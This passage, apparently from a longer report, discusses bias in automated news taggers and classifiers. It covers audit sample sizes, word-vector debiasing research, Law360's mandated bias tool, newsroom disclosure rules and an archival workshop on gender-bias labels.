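Comparisons between groups need far more articles, because chance can make a tagger look biased in a small sample. Suppose two of 20 articles about mosques have wrong labels and none of 20 about churches do. If the two failures fell at random among the 40 articles, both would land in the same group 49% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10% at the usual significance level, the auditors would need about 430 articles from each group. Word-swapping tests generally need fewer, because they compare each article with an altered copy of itself.

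### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a label | An insulting or dated term | All the scores, and so all the wrong labels | Links from the old term to the new one |
| Deleting a label | All its false positives | Articles that need the label | Its correct uses |
| New annotation | Mistakes and prejudices in the old labels | Groups that the articles themselves leave out | Annotators' time |
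| Retraining on recent text | New names and subjects | Prejudices in recent journalism | New labelled examples every few years |
| Altering word vectors | Direct links between a word and a group | Indirect links through other words | Little computing, but a risk of false confidence |
| Human review | Errors that reviewers recognise | Whatever they don't read | Staff time every day |
| Withdrawal | All future errors | Labels already in the archive | Every useful label |

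No single remedy would fix all of the New York Times classifier's failures. Retraining on recent text would probably teach it what "BLM" now means. Labelling the story about anti-Asian discrimination correctly would require a new label and enough annotated examples. Weakening the link between "racism" and "blacks" would also require many articles about racism against other groups.

Annotating 10,000 articles takes 1,000 hours if three people each spend two minutes on every article. Deleting a label takes almost no work by comparison, which helps to explain why Google removed the label "gorilla" from its Photos app.

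A small site can have people review the labels on every article, since checking 200 articles a day at one minute each takes a little over three hours. A larger publisher could have people check only labels that name social groups or accuse someone of something, but the reviewers would not see articles that should have received one of these labels and didn't.

News organisations already make similar choices about translation software. Sharma, in *It's a feature, not a bug*, reports that the Dutch public broadcaster NPO abandoned tools for translating into Arabic and Chinese because the results were unreliable. Reuters staff who found gender bias in translations were trying to fix it by looking for a better tool, training small models of their own, and having a language model check the translated text. The last option costs little, but the checking model may have the same bias as the translation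 tool.

### Removing associations from word vectors

The most technical remedy is also the one with the clearest published test. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender associations from word vectors after training. They estimated a "gender direction", *g*, from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". For each word that should be neutral, they then subtracted the part of its vector that lies along this direction:

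$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Here *w* is the word's original vector and *g* has a length of 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. The change reduced the obvious stereotypes. Ten raters judged the pairing of "midwife" with "doctor" biased before the change. Afterwards, the most criticised pairing on their published list was "hostess" with "bartender", judged biased by eight raters.

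Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that subtracting the gender direction from word vectors mostly hides the bias. The subtraction changes a word's relation to "he" and "she" but barely changes its relation to other words.

| Word | Original vector | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | (0.3, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.9, 0.1) |
| "receptionist" | (0.3, 0.8, 0.3) | (0, 0.8, 0.3) |
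| "captain" | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.9) | (0, 0.2, 0.9) |

The cosine similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist", two jobs stereotyped as female, is 0.97 both before and after the correction. The similarity of "nurse" and "captain" rises only from 0.19 to 0.32, so "captain" is still far from both.

Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern in the real vectors. They took the 500 words with the strongest male association and the 500 with the strongest female association, and had a program divide them into two clusters by similarity alone. Before the removal, the clusters matched the original associations for 99.9% of the words. Afterwards they still matched for 92.5%, compared with about half for random clusters. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 of the altered vectors correctly guessed the original association of 88.9% of 4,000 other words.

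This is strong evidence that a classifier could relearn a stereotype from the altered vectors, though it does not measure how often one would. It also concerns gender, whereas the Times label concerned race. Bolukbasi and colleagues mentioned indirect associations in a longer version of their paper, but Gonen and Goldberg showed how many of them remained in the altered vectors.

Both papers are dated in one respect, because modern language models have no fixed table of word vectors to correct. Newer remedies have a mixed record. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Bach and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies in which attempts to reduce bias worked, others in which they had no conclusive effect, and a few in which they made matters worse.

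### Naming a group or leaving it out

Some remedies for one harm cause another. Deleting the labels that name social groups is the obvious way to avoid reifying those groups, but it conflicts with the obvious way to avoid erasing them, which is to keep the labels and apply them correctly. If a newspaper deletes "Muslims" from its list of labels, its tagger can never wrongly label anyone Muslim, but readers will find it much harder to search for reports of attacks on Muslims.

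Katzman and colleagues describe the same conflict in attempts to make labels equal. Requiring similar labels for pictures of Black and white football players would prevent some stereotypes, but could also hide how race has affected the players' lives. Filters can also cause erasure, as when the blogging site Tumblr banned "adult content" and removed posts from queer communities as well.

Katzman and colleagues suggest that the right balance depends on how the labels are used. A social media company might remove a label because the risk of demeaning someone is too high. The makers of a description tool for blind people might reasonably decide that leaving a group out is worse than sometimes mislabelling someone, since their users can't see the picture for themselves.

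In news, it also matters whether a label describes a topic or a person. The label "Asian Americans" on an article about discrimination against them describes the article's topic and need not classify any individual. *DIANES* (2022) presents a research tool that uses names to guess the race of people quoted in an article, so that reporters and editors can check whether they rely too heavily on white sources. In a test on names from the US census, the tool was right 82% of the time about whether a person was white, and 81% of the time when choosing among six categories.

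The tool is wrong about nearly one name in five, and it displays each guess in a table beside the person's words. But a newsroom that refuses to count its sources by race may never notice that it hardly quotes anyone who isn't white. It could avoid much of this conflict by asking people how they identify, although that takes time and some would rather not answer.

### Publishers that use software against bias

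Some publishers see classifiers as a way to remove prejudice from journalism. On 15 May 2025, the legal news service Law360 told staff that every story must go through its AI tools, including one that flags "biased" sentences and suggests more neutral wording. It also made automated story tagging compulsory. Roush (2025), in *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered “bias” tool*, credits the news to Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab. Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories* gives a fuller account. A few weeks before the order, an executive at LexisNexis, Law360's parent company, had cited readers' complaints of liberal bias in Law360's coverage of the Trump administration.

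The aim is defensible, because reporters can't easily see their own habits and software can check hundreds of stories a day. Staff could reject the tool's suggestions, and mostly did. But the tool flagged a statement that no president in 60 years had mobilised a state's National Guard without the governor's request, on the grounds that it might subtly criticise the administration. It also often treated quotations as evidence that the reporter was biased.

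One of the tool's suggestions could have caused a representational harm. An article about an anaesthesiologist who had sued for sex and disability discrimination said that the case highlighted ableism and sexism in healthcare. The tool advised giving the facts of the lawsuit "without suggesting its broader implications". An editor might fairly want the claim about healthcare attributed to someone, since a lawsuit is only an allegation. But a rule against ever mentioning wider discrimination would erase the part that sex and disability play in such cases.

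Deck reviewed nearly a dozen examples, which employees described as typical. Critics of the tool had a reason to pick bad ones, so the examples do not give an error rate. More than 90% of the union's members signed a petition to make the tool voluntary.

A University of Florida project offers a better case for this kind of software. Sharma describes its tool, Authentically, which flags words with positive or negative sentiment. The team found that reports on Black Lives Matter protesters used fire-related words such as "ignite" and "erupt" even when the marches were peaceful. An editor could miss this pattern when reading one story, but the software can reveal it across many stories without rewriting any of them. An article from the Reynolds Journalism Institute questions whether automated systems can assess news bias at all, because reporting always involves interpretation. That is a strong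 objection to scoring an article's bias, but a weaker one to counting its verbs.

### Newsroom rules and calls for disclosure

According to Sharma, the Financial Times' checklist for AI products covers whether the training data is representative, whether staff have tested for fairness across demographic groups, and whether they can disable the model if something goes wrong. Disabling a model prevents new errors but leaves its old labels in the archive. If the newspaper stored the date and tagger version with each label, it could later find and remove a bad batch.

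Such rules have more force in a contract. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its agreement with its journalists' union, the NewsGuild. NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse* explains that Politico had introduced AI tools without the required 60 days' notice and without human oversight. The union later announced that neither of the two tools would return. The same terms could cover an automated tagger, although the case did not concern harmful labels.

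The main practical objection to thorough checks is that they take time. Sharma attended a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute in London where researchers presented 33 kinds of bias, with questions to discuss for each. Sharma doubted that a busy newsroom could go through the same exercise. An audit of one suspected harm is much more manageable.

Bhargava and colleagues want newsrooms to know what data a system was trained on as well as how it performs, but they expect that vendors won't disclose this without collective pressure. In Fearn's *How to prevent AI from exacerbating diversity and inclusion in the journalism*, the data specialist Serena Huang calls for audits of the people, perspectives and language represented in training data. Huang also wants publishers to disclose their use of AI to readers.

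Disclosure alone did not expose the problem with Media Cloud's topic labels. Its team described the source of the labels in 2021, four years before the audit of the label "blacks" appeared. But because the training articles were available, Bhargava and colleagues could count how staff had used the label and offer an explanation. Outsiders who find a fault in a commercial tagger usually can't do this.

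### Archivists and the idea of a bias-free model

Havens and colleagues question whether an unbiased model is a sensible goal. They built research classifiers that flag gender-biased language without removing it. They trained the classifiers on 11,888 descriptions from the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue, in which five annotators had marked gendered words, stereotypes, and omissions of someone's identity or contribution.

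The classifiers' best F1 scores were 0.843 for stereotypes and 0.682 for omissions. The annotators' average agreement with one another, also measured by F1, was only 0.427 across the two categories. This comparison favours the classifiers, because the researchers scored them against a combined set that included nearly everything any annotator had marked. The low agreement matters more, because it means new annotation cannot simply replace biased labels with correct ones.

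Havens and colleagues then showed the labels to ten of the university's archivists, librarians, curators and managers in a two-hour workshop. Some worried that marking a gendered word was a first step towards deleting it. Old records often identify a woman only as "Mrs" and a surname, so the title can be a historian's only clue to who she was. One participant explained that "if you lose 'Mrs.' then you lose all of their identity".

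The participants also found gender bias in the scheme for detecting it. The annotators had applied the label "Occupation" only to job titles, so they did not label a woman's "housekeeping" or Queen Elizabeth II's "coronation". Participants disagreed about what counted as a stereotype. One argued that calling a woman's interest in housekeeping a stereotype could be unfair to her if housekeeping had been her life's mission. Another thought the stereotype was in reducing her reading to "general interests".

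In the hardest case, a person had called themselves a "Highland traveler" in the archive's records. A present-day member of that community asked the archive to replace the term, now considered derogatory, with "Gypsy Roma Traveler". The archive could not follow one person's choice of words without overriding the other's. The participants preferred to keep as many terms as possible and explain them, with dates, although they disliked how clumsy this would make the descriptions.

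The participants wanted the classifiers to flag descriptions for a person to review, and none spoke of removing bias altogether. They thought the counts might help them argue for more staff, but showed little interest in the charts of the classifiers' accuracy. When one collection of slides got very high counts, one participant suspected a fault in the data, while another thought the collection's colonial origins explained them.

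Havens and colleagues conclude that bias depends on context, that communities can want incompatible things, and that some bias is inevitable because describing anything means choosing what to mention. The evidence comes from a workshop where ten colleagues at one institution discussed their own catalogue, and some found the exercise intimidating. The workshop did not test whether the flags led to better descriptions.

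The argument is strongest for archives, which need to preserve evidence of past prejudice. But a newspaper can leave an old article unchanged and still correct the label that software attached to it last week. Some bias is inevitable, but not every error is a matter of perspective. The archivists' disagreement over "Highland traveler" has no neutral solution, but an editor can remove the label "blacks" from an article about anti-Asian discrimination without first defining a bias-free tagger.
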